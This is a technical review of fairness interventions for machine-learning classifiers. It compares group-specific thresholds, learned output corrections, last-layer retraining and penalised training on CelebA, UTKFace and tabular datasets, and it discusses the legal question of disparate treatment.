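Thresholds chosen for one attribute can also hurt groups defined by several. In *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025), threshold optimisation lowered accuracy for the worst-off intersectional group by 13.3 percentage points on average. Much of this loss arose because the thresholds were chosen for high balanced accuracy, while the other methods kept their default thresholds. Measured by balanced accuracy, the loss was 3.2 points.

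Adjusting thresholds looks better when the training data is poor. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) tested fairness methods on synthetic tables with noise added to protect privacy. Output post-processing offered the best balance between fairness and usefulness, though results varied by method.

### When the sensitive attribute is unknown

To set thresholds without knowing each person's sensitive attribute, Xian and Zhao (2024), in *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification*, replace it with a prediction. For demographic parity with two classes, their model labels a photograph x blond when

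P(blond | x) ≥ P(woman | x) × t_women + P(man | x) × t_men

If the thresholds are 0.6 for women and 0.3 for men, a photograph with an 80% chance of showing a woman has a threshold of 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.54.

Equalized odds depends on the true label as well, which is also unknown when the model is in use. The model therefore estimates the probability of each of the four groups, such as blond men, and predicts "blond" when

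2 × P(blond | x) − 1 + Σ v_g × P(g | x) ≥ 0

The sum is over the four groups g, and each group has one number, v_g. A positive v_g for blond men lowers the threshold for photographs that may show a blond man.

The procedure, called LinearPost, first trains predictors for the label and the group, with no fairness penalty. A linear program then finds the values of v_g that minimise the expected error within the allowed gap. This step needs no labels because it uses the predictors' outputs instead. LinearPost also adds tiny random noise to the scores to break ties, which provides the randomness that exact fairness can require.

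The group predictor has to be calibrated, but it doesn't have to be very accurate. When it gives photographs a 70% chance of showing a blond woman, about 70% of them should show one, and this must hold separately at each combination of its other outputs. Xian and Zhao prove that the fairness guarantee then holds, apart from the error from fitting the thresholds to a limited sample. Without calibration, the actual gap can exceed the allowed one. Errors in the group predictor can also reduce accuracy more as the allowed gap shrinks.

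Xian and Zhao tested LinearPost on tabular data and on 393,423 short biographies, from which a BERT language model identified the person's occupation among 28 options. Methods that add fairness during training were sometimes more accurate, but in most cases they could not make the gaps as small as LinearPost did. Post-processing was usually even fairer when it used the true attribute.

Theoretical work has since moved towards treating the choice between changing the training and correcting the outputs as a practical matter. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives a method of each kind from the same formula, and neither needs the sensitive attribute at the time of use. The paper proves that both approach the best possible balance between accuracy and fairness as data and models improve. A developer with data on only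 182 blond men can't use that result to choose between them.

Part of the legal objection remains even when the attribute is inferred. Delaney and colleagues describe their version as a form of positive discrimination, because it changes scores based on perceived characteristics, and warn that it may be inappropriate for legal or ethical reasons. They add that other fairness methods may do the same thing less transparently.

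### Fine-tuning against output corrections

The main experimental evidence against output post-processing for neural networks comes from a 2020 study by Savani and colleagues. They compared ways of editing a trained network's weights with three output corrections, using COMPAS, the Adult income data, a bank's telephone marketing records and CelebA. They sought the highest balanced accuracy with a bias below 0.05, and gave any model that exceeded this limit a score of zero.

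The simplest edit multiplied every weight by random noise, repeated this many times and kept the best result. Another optimised one layer at a time. The most complex, adversarial fine-tuning, trained a second network to estimate the bias in each batch of examples. Because that estimate varies smoothly with the weights, gradient-based training could use it to reduce bias while also improving predictions.

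Savani and colleagues tuned the final layers of a ResNet-18, pretrained on ImageNet, on 40,000 CelebA images to predict whether a person looked young. The sensitive attribute was skin tone, which another classifier estimated. The table shows balanced accuracy in three runs, without the bias limit.

| Method | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.819 | 0.823 | 0.830 |
| Output: reject option | 0.840 | 0.833 | 0.852 |
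| Output: equalized odds | 0.978 | 0.978 | 0.977 |
| Output: calibrated equalized odds | 0.837 | 0.804 | 0.837 |
| Weights: random noise | 0.784 | 0.777 | 0.801 |
| Weights: one layer at a time | 0.762 | 0.889 | 0.750 |
| Weights: adversarial fine-tuning | 0.914 | 0.917 | 0.905 |

Savani and colleagues conclude that editing the weights significantly outperformed correcting the outputs, and that adversarial fine-tuning tended to be the best of the edits on CelebA. The 0.978 for equalized odds post-processing seems more likely to come from a fault in the evaluation than from such a large improvement. The method only relabels the predictions of a network that scores about 0.82, and skin tone is a weak predictor of age.

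The comparison only partly meets Cruz and Hardt's standards. All the methods started from the same trained network, but adversarial fine-tuning continued to train it on the prediction task. The rise in balanced accuracy from about 0.82 to 0.91 suggests that the scores themselves improved. Applying thresholds to the fine-tuned network as well, as in unprocessing, would have tested this.

The methods also had different goals. Savani and colleagues tuned the weight edits, including the choice of a final threshold, for balanced accuracy within the 0.05 limit, while each output correction was designed to improve its own fairness measure. They acknowledge this difference but reply that on tabular data the weight edits sometimes achieved both a higher objective score and lower bias, which different goals cannot easily explain.

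Three runs are also few for measuring something as unstable as bias. Savani and colleagues trained the same network on the bank data from ten random starting points. The standard deviation of accuracy was only 0.002, but that of the difference in true positive rates between age groups was 0.051, as large as the limit they set. The experiment shows that fine-tuning can improve a network that was only lightly adapted to its task, but not that it would outperform well-chosen thresholds on a good network.

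### Thresholds on images and text

Delaney and colleagues provide the best evidence that thresholds also work on images. They trained a ResNet-50 on CelebA to predict the target label and the person's gender, then used held-out data to choose thresholds based on the predicted gender. The table shows averages over two sets of labels, those that depend on gender and those that annotators applied inconsistently. The gap is the difference between men's and women's true positive rates, in percentage points.

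| Method | Gender-dependent, accuracy | Gender-dependent, gap | Inconsistent, accuracy | Inconsistent, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 86.7% | 26.4 | 83.0% | 21.9 |
| Adversarial training | 86.1% | 25.0 | 82.5% | 29.1 |
| Domain-independent training | 85.6% | 6.5 | 82.3% | 17.2 |
| Thresholds by predicted gender | 85.8% | 3.9 | 82.1% | 2.4 |

The thresholds reduced the gap by more than 85% and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. They had the advantage of using held-out data for fairness, which last-layer retraining can also do.

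The results on text were more mixed. On hate speech from Twitter, thresholds cut the gap between men and women from 21.4 to 2.1 points, while a fairness penalty applied during training cut it only to 13.2. But thresholds also lowered accuracy from 89.8% to 84.7%, while the penalty lowered it only to 89.1%. On toxic comments grouped by religion, a demographic parity penalty did about as well as thresholds, with a gap of 3.7 points against 3.8 and an accuracy of 85.5% against 85.0%. Using people's true attributes instead of predicted ones didn't reliably improve the results, so Delaney and colleagues attribute the mixed results to the small number of positive examples.

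CelebA has the same shortage, with only 182 blond men in its validation set. A threshold is a single number, so it is harder to overfit than a last layer with 1,026 parameters. Even so, if a threshold correctly labels 80% of those men, the standard error of that rate is about three percentage points.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare output post-processing with last-layer retraining under a fairness penalty on images or text. *FAIR-SIGHT* (2025) comes close. It corrects a vision model's outputs on CelebA and UTKFace, but compares this method with adversarial training and FairBatch, both of which retrain the model.

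Researchers draw the line between adjusting outputs and changing weights in different places. A review of methods in *Toward Calibrated, Fair, and accurate Deepfake Detection* (2026) classes Fair-FLIP as post-processing, although Fair-FLIP changes the last layer's weights. It reduces the weight of features that vary widely between demographic groups and increases the weight of stable ones, without retraining.

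## How far a last-layer edit differs from an output correction

Fair-FLIP is hard to classify because every change to the last layer is also a correction to the output. Let w be the last layer's weights for "blond" minus its weights for "not blond", b the matching constant and z the features, so that the network predicts "blond" when w·z + b is above zero. If retraining changes the weights by Δ and the constant by δ, the new score is

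(w + Δ)·z + (b + δ) = (w·z + b) + (Δ·z + δ)

The first bracket on the right is the old score, and the second is a correction that depends on the features. A developer could get the same predictions as the retrained network by leaving the original network unchanged, calculating the correction in a separate program and adding it to the old score.

This holds for any retrained last layer, whatever data or penalty produced it. The reverse is not always true. For example, a threshold that depends on a person's recorded sex is a last-layer edit only if some weighted sum of the features reproduces the record exactly. The practical difference between the methods is therefore the information the correction can use.

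| Correction to the old score | Needed when the model is in use | Numbers fitted | Can reorder people of the same sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| A constant for each sex | The score and the person's sex | 2 | No |
| A multiple of the predicted gender, plus a constant | The features | 2, plus a layer that predicts gender | Only where the predictions vary within a sex |
| Any weighted sum of the features, plus a constant | The features | 513 for a ResNet-18 | Yes |

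### When the edit is a different threshold for men

In the earlier two-feature example, where z₁ measures light hair and z₂ a feminine face, a last-layer edit gave the same predictions as a separate threshold for each sex. The edit changes the score from 2z₁ + 1.5z₂ − 2 to 2z₁ − 1, which adds 1 − 1.5z₂. If z₂ is exactly 1 for women and 0 for men, this lowers every woman's score by 0.5 and raises every man's by 1, which is equivalent to using thresholds of 0.5 for women and −1 for men on the old score.

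In this small model, any edit that keeps a positive weight on z₁ is equivalent to setting one threshold for men and another for women. Because z₂ is constant within each group, a higher score always means lighter hair within that group, both before and after the edit. Real networks have more features. Suppose a third feature, z₃, measures how bright the lighting is. An edit that reduces its weight can move a blond man in a dark photograph ahead of a brown-haired man in a bright one. Changing the threshold for men can't do this because it leaves their ranking the same.

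### When the gender cue is noisy

Now suppose z₂ varies within each sex. The table shows a blond woman whose face the network scores as only slightly feminine, and a dark-haired man whose face it scores as fairly feminine.

| | z₁ | z₂ | Old score | Prediction with thresholds by sex | Edited score and prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blond woman | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.25 | Not blond (below 0.5) | 0.8, blond |
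| Non-blond man | 0.2 | 0.6 | −0.7 | Blond (above −1) | −0.6, not blond |

The edit classifies both people correctly, while the thresholds misclassify them both. The old layer had given the woman only 0.45 points for looking feminine, but her threshold is set as if she had received the full 1.5. The edit removes exactly the points each person received. An edit that removes weight from a misleading cue can therefore do better than thresholds based on people's true sex.

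An edit can also add weight to a cue that the old layer ignored, and then the noise does harm. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, created synthetic hiring data in which past decisions depended only on work experience. Men averaged 11 years of experience and women averaged 5. Women also had longer hair, which had played no part in the decisions. The researchers then trained a linear classifier under a constraint on hiring rates, using sex during training but not afterwards.

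The classifier nearly equalised the hiring rates by favouring long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with at least 12 years of experience and accepted several long-haired men whose experience alone would not have been enough. A last layer on frozen features is the same kind of model, so a penalty could push it towards the same solution.

Lipton and colleagues found a milder version in records of about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme, after relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. The applicants' other details predicted gender only weakly (AUC 0.59). The constraint made the model reject 43 more students in the test half, five of them women.

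These examples fit a more general result. Yang, Huang and Chang (2025), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features*, derived the most accurate classifier that keeps unfairness within a chosen limit. If the classifier may use the sensitive attribute, it has one threshold for each demographic group. If it may not, each person's threshold depends on their probability of belonging to each group. Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, had already found such individual thresholds for a single attribute with two values.

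A last-layer edit can only approximate the second rule, because a probability levels off near 0 and 1 while a weighted sum keeps growing. Methods that aim for the same ideal classifier can also perform differently on limited data. Yang and colleagues built two such methods, one that changes the training and one that corrects the outputs. The training method often balanced fairness and accuracy better, and its advantage was larger on COMPAS, the smaller of their two datasets.

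### Why penalised training and penalised correction agree

The additive identity shows that a developer can rewrite a finished edit as a correction. *FRAPPÉ* goes further and shows when a developer who starts from the trained model and learns only a correction will arrive at the same edit. Ţifrea and colleagues add a learned function of the input to the old score and choose it to minimise

distance between the old and new outputs + α × fairness penalty

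Their Proposition 3.1 states that, for linear and logistic regression, this objective has the same solution as training from the start with the penalty. A two-class last layer on frozen features is a logistic regression, so the result applies to it directly.

The proof for logistic regression is short. Let v contain all the weights, with the constant included as the weight of an extra feature that always equals 1. For n images with features zᵢ and labels yᵢ (1 for blond, 0 otherwise), the average prediction loss is

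L(v) = F(v) − v·g

F(v) = average of log(1 + e^(v·zᵢ))

g = average of yᵢzᵢ

The labels appear only in g. Let v₀ be the base layer, the one that minimises L without a penalty. The slope of L is zero there, so

∇F(v₀) = g

The distance in the proposition, called a Bregman divergence, is the gap between F and its straight-line approximation at v₀:

D(v, v₀) = F(v) − F(v₀) − ∇F(v₀)·(v − v₀)

Replacing ∇F(v₀) with g gives

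D(v, v₀) = [F(v) − v·g] − [F(v₀) − v₀·g] = L(v) − L(v₀)

Now add any fairness penalty R(v), multiplied by α, to both sides:

D(v, v₀) + αR(v) = L(v) + αR(v) − L(v₀)

The left side is the objective for the correction. The right side is the objective for penalised training minus a number that does not depend on v, so the same v minimises both objectives.

In logistic regression, D is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. For example, suppose ten photographs have identical features and seven of them show blond people. The base layer gives each photograph a 0.7 probability of showing a blond person, with an average loss of 0.6109. Lowering the probability to 0.6 raises the loss to 0.6325. The increase of 0.0216 equals the divergence between probabilities of 0.7 and 0.6. Staying close to the base layer's probabilities therefore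 has the same effect as continuing to fit the labels, so the distance term needs no labels.

### Conditions, and how they apply to FDR

The base layer must be at the exact minimum of the prediction loss. Early stopping breaks this condition, and so does weight decay unless F includes the same term. The minimum must also exist, which it doesn't if a last layer can separate the classes perfectly, because larger weights then always lower the loss. This is a real risk with small balanced sets. It is less of a concern for FDR on CelebA, where an unpenalised layer mislabelled 9.3% of the 6,276 images. Even there, training for a fixed number of steps may stop short of the minimum.

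The proof holds only if the correction can use any weighted sum of the same features, the distance covers the same images as the prediction loss, and both methods use the same penalty, penalty data and α. It fails when the whole neural network is retrained, because the score is then no longer a weighted sum of fixed features.

The penalty R can take any form. If R is the largest group loss minus the average loss and α is 1, the result is the max-min objective. However, two methods with the same objective can still reach different results when the penalty creates several local minima, as the equalized odds penalty can. FDR starts its new layer from scratch, while a correction normally starts from zero change, so they could end at different minima.

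The data condition matters most for FDR, which fits the new last layer to the balanced set, whereas the old layer was fit to the unbalanced training set. The old layer therefore does not minimise the loss on the balanced set and cannot serve as v₀. A correction that stayed close to the old layer's outputs would partly preserve its errors on blond men, while FDR fits the true labels of 1,569 blond men.

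The proposition therefore applies to FDR only relative to a base layer fitted to the balanced set without a penalty. We can then split FDR's result into two changes, the move from the old layer to this base layer and a fairness correction on top. The first may matter more, since *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) attributes the success of last-layer retraining mainly to better group balance in the held-out data.

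### How well learned corrections work

Ţifrea and colleagues tested whether the equivalence holds in networks that the proof does not cover. They took four existing methods that build fairness into training and made a correction-only version of each. For two of the methods, the base model had three hidden layers, but the correction was only a linear function of the input. They varied the penalty weight, repeated each setting ten times and compared the resulting trade-offs between fairness and error.

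The trade-offs were similar for demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds. The data covered income, reoffending and school exam results from the United States and Brazil. The method also worked on a dataset about crime in American communities, where the sensitive attribute was an ethnic group's share of the population. Group-specific thresholds cannot handle such a continuous attribute without first dividing it into bands.

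Learned corrections also compared well with FairProjection, a strong method that adjusts scores separately for each demographic group. With random forests as the base models, the corrections could reduce the average of the differences between groups in true and false positive rates by a further 32% to 53%, depending on the dataset, with little increase in prediction error.

Output corrections showed their clearest advantage over full training on the Adult data with one group label per thousand training examples. In that setting, training the whole network with MinDiff overfitted the fairness penalty and did no better than a crude baseline that ignored the model for randomly chosen people and gave them the favourable outcome. Training only the correction kept both the fairness gap and the prediction error low. Ţifrea and colleagues attribute this to separating prediction from fairness correction,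 which lets a developer control overfitting in each. Last-layer retraining also separates them, so the result supports small corrections in general, whether inside or outside the network.

The evidence on images is limited. On CelebA, a learned correction performed about as well as Fairness Reprogramming, a method that adds a border or patch to each photograph before the network sees it, but the experiment did not include last-layer retraining.

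Ţifrea and colleagues also found that, on the Adult income data, the learned correction was strongly correlated with marital status and relationship even among people of the same sex. On COMPAS, it was correlated with the number of previous offences among people of the same race. A group-specific threshold is constant within each group, so it cannot be correlated with any other feature there.

They take this to mean that the correction uses information that helps predict the label. That is plausible, but a noisy guess at gender would produce the same pattern. In the hiring example, the adjustment varies with hair length among women, although hair length is irrelevant to the job. The correlations show that learned corrections do more than apply a fixed threshold to each demographic group, but they don't show whether the extra variation is useful.

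### Merging a gender layer into the last layer

A developer can also build group thresholds into the last layer deliberately. Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022), in *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, trained a network with two final layers on the same features. One produced the task score f, and the other produced a gender score g, trained to be close to 0 or 1. They then searched for two numbers, a₁ and a₂, that made the combined score

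F = f + a₁g + a₂

satisfy demographic parity with as little loss of accuracy as possible. Both layers are weighted sums of the same features, so they merge into one:

F = (w_f + a₁w_g)·z + (b_f + a₁b_g + a₂)

The merged network has the ordinary architecture with a single output layer. In the additive identity, Δ is a₁w_g. The edit is an explicit group threshold based on predicted gender, but you can't tell this from the network's structure.

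The method worked well because the gender score was about 98% accurate on CelebA. Lohaus and colleagues tried to reduce the demographic parity gap by 80% for eight labels. The merged layer succeeded on all eight, and its accuracy was within 0.8 percentage points of the accuracy achieved with thresholds based on recorded gender. Training the whole network with a penalty succeeded on only one label.

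Delaney and colleagues extended the merging step from demographic parity to other fairness measures. This report earlier described their CelebA results as the effect of setting thresholds by predicted gender. Those results came from merged networks, so they are also results for a last-layer edit. On 14 other CelebA labels that depend little on gender, merging reduced the gap in true positive rates from 16.5 to 3.2 percentage points.

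Delaney and colleagues trained the gender layer with a squared loss for the same reason as Lohaus and colleagues. An ordinary classification loss lets the raw gender score grow without limit, and a large score could override confident decisions about the task. With the squared loss, the gender scores form two separate clusters, so a weighted sum of the task and gender scores closely imitates a separate threshold for each gender.

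### How penalties change the features

Lohaus and colleagues suspected that ordinary fairness penalties unintentionally lead to the same kind of solution. They trained ResNet-50 networks on 72 pairs of CelebA attributes, with one attribute as the label and the other as the sensitive attribute, and used twelve penalty weights for each pair. The penalty was the squared demographic parity gap. They then froze each trained network and fitted a linear classifier to predict the sensitive attribute from its features.

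In 71 of the 72 experiments, the protected attribute tended to become easier to predict from the network's features as the penalty grew stronger, and the trend was statistically significant in 62. When the task was to predict attractiveness, the accuracy of predicting gender from the features rose by more than eight percentage points to 98%, even though the penalty was meant to make the attractiveness predictions independent of gender.

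This finding does not carry over to last-layer retraining, because the features are frozen and gender is as easy to read from them after the edit as before. In the attractiveness task, a linear classifier could already identify gender about 90% of the time from the features of the network trained without a penalty. A last-layer edit could still use that information, but would misjudge more people than a network trained to sharpen it.

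The merging algebra also carries over, but the merged networks may not be as accurate, because Lohaus et al. and Delaney et al. trained their feature extractors to predict gender as well as the task label, which standard training does not do.

### Whether such models treat people differently by sex

American anti-discrimination law distinguishes disparate treatment, treating people differently because they belong to a protected group, from disparate impact, where a seemingly neutral practice substantially harms such a group. Lohaus and colleagues point to a 1991 amendment to Title VII of the Civil Rights Act that bars employers from using different cutoff scores for employment tests by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, even to correct an inequality. They say European law leaves more room for such remedies.

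Lohaus and colleagues argue that a model can produce disparate treatment even if it does not receive the sensitive attribute when in use, contrary to what fairness researchers have often assumed. First, inferring sex from a photograph instead of receiving it as an input is no defence, since courts have recognised discrimination through proxies. They cite *Hunt v. Cromartie*, in which the plaintiffs argued that location had stood in for race. Second, their merged network plainly adjusts scores by inferred gender. Third, courts accept indirect evidence that similarly situated people systematically received different treatment, so a model that behaves like the merged network raises the same problem.

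To support the third step, they imitated penalised networks with the formula f + a₁g + a₂. The imitation matched the original's decisions about as well as a second penalised network did when trained from a different random start. They then replaced each person's gender score with the typical score for the other gender. This changed up to 30% of decisions in the fairest models for predicting attractiveness, whereas retraining from a new random start changed about 7%. In the models for predicting smiles, where the penalty had barely reduced the gap, few decisions changed and the test was inconclusive.

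The test can also flag a model that ignores gender. In the two-feature example, the edited layer computes 2z₁ − 1 and does not use z₂. A dark-haired woman with z₁ = 0.2 has an old score of −0.1 and a correction of −0.5, which add up to −0.6. Giving her the men's correction of 1 raises the total to 0.9 and changes the prediction to "blond". This result is misleading because the swap changes the gender term in the correction but not the one in the old score. If z₂ changed in both places, the prediction would stay the same.

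Lohaus and colleagues recognise the legal side of this problem. Anyone can subtract a gender term from a model and call the remainder the original score, so comparing people by that score is meaningful only if those with similar scores are similarly situated. They accept that this may not be true when the original model learned from biased data. If the old last layer misses most blond men, for example, a defender of the edit could argue that people with the same old score may not have equally blond hair.

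Legal scholars disagree about how far the prohibition reaches. Lohaus and colleagues report that Kroll and co-authors consider it safer to build fairness into an algorithm's design than to adjust its scores afterwards. On that view, retraining the last layer with a penalty looks safer than using thresholds, even when both give identical predictions. Hellman argues that using a protected attribute can be lawful, because disparate treatment depends on intent. Bent, by contrast, argues that combining racial data with any fairness constraint shows an intent to treat races differently.

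Lohaus and colleagues take a position in between and would judge each system by how it behaves on its own data. Their objection is strongest when the original model is very unequal and the developer strictly enforces demographic parity. They think measures that equalise error rates are less likely to amount to disparate treatment. This matters for FDR, which uses such measures rather than demographic parity.

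Lipton and colleagues draw a different conclusion from the same equivalence. They consider a model that reconstructs the attribute from other features at least as legally suspect as one that uses it openly. Where the law allows it, they prefer explicit thresholds, which preserve the ranking of people within each group and are easier for policymakers to understand.

These arguments describe the law as the researchers saw it in 2017 and 2022, and later statutes or rulings may have changed it. Neither paper reports a court decision on a penalised neural network.

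### A test for hidden group thresholds

The equivalence shows that a last-layer edit can act as a group threshold, but not how often trained edits do. Researchers could measure this with little computation by fitting several last layers to the balanced set on frozen features, one without a penalty and the others with increasing values of α. For each test photograph, the correction is the penalised score minus the unpenalised score. If the edit only shifted the threshold for each sex, the correction would take only two values. More variation among people of the same sex would mean that the edit is less like a group threshold.

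Variation in the scores matters only if it changes decisions. A second step would therefore find the pair of thresholds on the unpenalised score, one per gender, that best reproduces each penalised layer's decisions, and count the remaining disagreements. The benchmark would be how often two layers fitted to different random draws of the balanced set disagree with each other. If the thresholds disagree with the penalised layer no more often than that, the edit is in practice equivalent to group thresholds. Repeating the comparison with predicted gender would cover edits that rely on a noisy cue.

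The final step would distinguish edits that make the model stop using gender from edits that make it start. Researchers could measure the similarity between the last layer's weights and those of a linear classifier for sex, as Du and colleagues did. In a hair-colour model that favours women, if the similarity to the "female" weights fell to about zero, this would suggest that the edit had removed a bias, as 2z₁ − 1 does. A clearly negative value would suggest that the edit compensates men for looking male, much as the hiring model rewarded long hair. Running the test on many pairs of labels and attributes, such as the 72 that Lohaus and colleagues used, would show how common each outcome is.

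## Whether the penalty or the balanced data produces the gain

FDR changes both the data and the training objective, so a developer can't tell from its overall result whether the fairness penalty is worth adding. Mao and colleagues therefore fitted four versions of the last layer to the same frozen features, one for each combination of balanced or unbalanced data and penalty or no penalty. If balancing produced nearly all the gain, a developer could drop the penalty and use plain deep feature reweighting.

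### Four versions of the last layer

The two unbalanced versions use the ordinary validation set. The test results below are means over twenty runs and come from the workshop version of the paper.

| Dataset and measure | Neither | Balanced data only | Penalty only | Both (FDR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, equalized odds gap | 0.327 | 0.207 | 0.153 | 0.107 |
| CelebA, accuracy gap | 0.043 | 0.020 | 0.009 | 0.003 |
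| CelebA, worst-group accuracy | 0.598 | 0.732 | 0.717 | 0.803 |
| UTKFace, equalized odds gap | 0.152 | 0.104 | 0.140 | 0.026 |
| UTKFace, accuracy gap | 0.029 | 0.026 | 0.028 | 0.011 |
| UTKFace, worst-group accuracy | 0.689 | 0.727 | 0.726 | 0.745 |

Combining the penalty with balanced data gives the best result in every row, but how much the penalty helps depends on whether the data is balanced. On CelebA, the penalty reduces the equalized odds gap by 0.174 with unbalanced data and by 0.100 with balanced data, so the effects of the penalty and balancing partly overlap. On UTKFace, it reduces the gap by only 0.012 with unbalanced data but by 0.078 with balanced data, so there the penalty has little effect without balancing.

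The next table shows weighted accuracy for the same layers.

| Dataset and objective | Neither | Balanced data only | Penalty only | Both (FDR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, equalized odds | 0.913 | 0.908 | 0.901 | 0.892 |
| CelebA, accuracy equality | 0.913 | 0.908 | 0.904 | 0.900 |
| CelebA, max-min | 0.913 | 0.908 | 0.888 | 0.898 |
| UTKFace, equalized odds | 0.793 | 0.797 | 0.793 | 0.781 |
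| UTKFace, accuracy equality | 0.793 | 0.797 | 0.791 | 0.785 |
| UTKFace, max-min | 0.793 | 0.797 | 0.779 | 0.788 |

Balancing the data lowers accuracy by half a percentage point on CelebA and does not lower it on UTKFace. Adding the penalty to balanced data lowers accuracy by a further 0.8 to 1.6 points. For equalized odds on CelebA, the penalty lowers accuracy by 1.6 points and narrows the fairness gap by 10 points.

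With features from ImageNet, balancing the data accounts for most of the improvement on CelebA. The equalized odds gap is 0.412 with neither balancing nor the penalty, 0.302 with the penalty alone, 0.114 with balancing alone and 0.062 with both. On UTKFace, the penalty alone slightly widens the gap, from 0.185 to 0.197, while balancing alone reduces it to 0.127 and using both reduces it to 0.033.

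### Why the penalty may need balanced data

The printed formula for the equalized odds penalty may explain the UTKFace results. It divides errors by the total number of women or men instead of by the number in that group with the same true label. In the UTKFace validation set, 27% of the women and 44% of the men are over 35, so the term for missed older people is zero when the model misses older women about 62% more often than older men. On balanced data, the term is zero only when the model misses older women and older men at the same rate.

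The results on the images used for fitting are consistent with the penalty needing balanced data to reduce the equalized odds gap. On the unbalanced UTKFace set, adding the penalty raised the gap from 0.126 to 0.140, and with ImageNet features the gap rose from 0.174 to 0.214. Overfitting can't explain these increases, because they occurred on the same images used for fitting. On the balanced set, the penalty lowered the gap from 0.069 to 0.011.

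The CelebA results fit this account less well. The printed formula allows unequal error rates here too, yet the penalty reduced the gap on the unbalanced fitted data from 0.308 to 0.177. The released code may use different denominators from the printed formula. The workshop version also calls the prediction loss "weighted" without giving the weights. If those weights favour rare groups or classes, the penalty-only layer already includes some balancing.

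### Other differences between the four versions

The balanced set also contains more people from the rarest group. On CelebA, it has 1,569 blond men from the training and validation images, while the unbalanced set has the 182 from validation. On UTKFace, it has 2,477 older women, compared with 619 in the unbalanced set.

On CelebA, balancing the data raised worst-group accuracy under the max-min objective from 0.717 to 0.803. With unlimited data, balancing should make no difference to this objective, because it compares the average loss of each group, which does not depend on the size of the other groups. The gain probably came from the larger number of blond men in the balanced data. With 182 blond men in the fitting data, worst-group accuracy fell from 0.879 on that data to 0.717 on the test set, whereas with FDR it fell only from 0.868 to 0.803.

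Most of the added images of blond men had already been used to train the feature extractor, which can make a model look fairer than it is. Without a penalty, retraining the last layer on the balanced CelebA set gave an equalized odds gap of 0.100 on that set but about twice that, 0.207, on the test set. Retraining instead on the unbalanced validation images, which had not been used to train the feature extractor, gave similar gaps on those images (0.308) and the test set (0.327).

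The search for settings also favoured the penalty, because the penalized methods had more combinations to select from. Mao and colleagues tried three learning rates and four training lengths for every method, or 12 combinations. For the equalized odds and accuracy equality penalties, they also tried five values of α, which raised the total to 60 for each. For equalized odds on unbalanced CelebA data, the selected α was 10, the largest value allowed, so a stronger penalty might have done better. On unbalanced UTKFace data it was 0.5, the smallest.

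The winning setting was the one with the highest value of

AF = weighted accuracy − fairness gap

For max-min fairness, the score adds worst-group accuracy instead. One point of accuracy therefore counts as much as one point of fairness. This equal weighting favors FDR, but FDR's advantage on equalized odds does not depend on it. On CelebA, a developer would prefer balanced data alone only if they valued a one-point gain in accuracy more than six times as much as a one-point reduction in the equalized odds gap.

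Averaging over twenty runs reduces the noise from random starting weights, but every run is tested on the same 180 blond men, and the paper gives no standard deviations. If the gap comes from blond men's true positive rate, the penalty's contribution on balanced data (0.100) corresponds to about 18 photographs. The 0.046 that balancing adds to the penalty's effect corresponds to only about eight, so it is much less certain.

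### Last-layer retraining without a penalty

Hill and colleagues studied balancing on its own, using Waterbirds, CelebA, CivilComments and MultiNLI. They wanted to explain why earlier work had found gains from refitting the last layer even when the held-out data was as unbalanced as the training set.

The first suspected explanation was neural collapse, in which the features of all training examples in a class cluster around the class average. Most blond people in CelebA are women, so the average for "blond" would mostly reflect women, and a last layer fitted to collapsed features would classify blond men poorly. Held-out examples do not collapse in this way, so a new last layer fitted to them might find the boundary with the widest margin between the classes, which some theory links to good worst-group accuracy.

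The measure of collapse compares the spread of features within classes, Σ_A, with the spread between class averages, Σ_R:

NC₁ = trace(Σ_A Σ_R⁺) / number of classes

Here Σ_R⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of Σ_R, and multiplying by it serves as division by Σ_R. NC₁ is zero under complete collapse, but it did not approach zero on any of the four datasets, even after more than three times the usual training. The new last layers were still far from the widest-margin boundary after ten times the usual number of steps, and a group's margin predicted its test accuracy poorly. Hill and colleagues therefore rejected the explanation.

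They then varied the ratio of the smaller group to the larger within each class from 0.05 to 1, separately for the original training data and the retraining data, while keeping the amount of data in each stage constant. To make the comparison fair, they also gave the held-out examples to the network with standard training.

Last-layer retraining clearly helped only when its data were better balanced than the original training data, and it hurt when they were worse balanced. Worst-group accuracy after retraining tended to be close to that of a whole network trained at the same group ratio. The correlation between the two was above 0.99 on CivilComments and about 0.9 or higher on Waterbirds, but it ranged from 0.35 to 0.93 on CelebA. Average accuracy hardly changed with the ratio. Worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI fell as the ratio approached 1, so equal groups were not always best.

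One of Mao and colleagues' results is hard to reconcile with this. Their standard network had a worst-group accuracy of 0.268 on CelebA. Refitting its last layer to the unbalanced validation set raised this to 0.598, although blond men make up 0.9% of both the training and the validation images. The network may have memorised its training images, in which case new images would help even if they were equally unbalanced. Or the weights in the loss, which are not specified, may have partly corrected the imbalance. Neither paper tests these explanations.

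### Balancing without group labels

Class-balanced last-layer retraining, which LaBonte and co-authors proposed in 2023, equalises only the number of examples with each label, so it needs no record of gender. It still improves the balance between groups. If half of the CelebA training images showed blond people, the share of blond men would rise from 0.9% to 2.9%.

Hill and colleagues argue that the gains originally reported for this method came partly from weak baselines. LaBonte and co-authors had trained the whole network by sampling the rarer class more often, which works badly on CelebA and CivilComments and so leaves a new last layer much room to improve the results. On Waterbirds, they had retrained on validation data with much better balanced groups. Waterbirds on land make up 11% of that set but only 1.2% of the training set.

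Retraining the last layer with class balancing could make a poorly balanced network perform as well as the best class-balanced one. On CelebA, giving more weight to the rarer class while training the whole network produced very low worst-group accuracy, but refitting the last layer restored it, so the features were evidently still useful. On MultiNLI, whose classes are already balanced, standard training beat every version of last-layer retraining.

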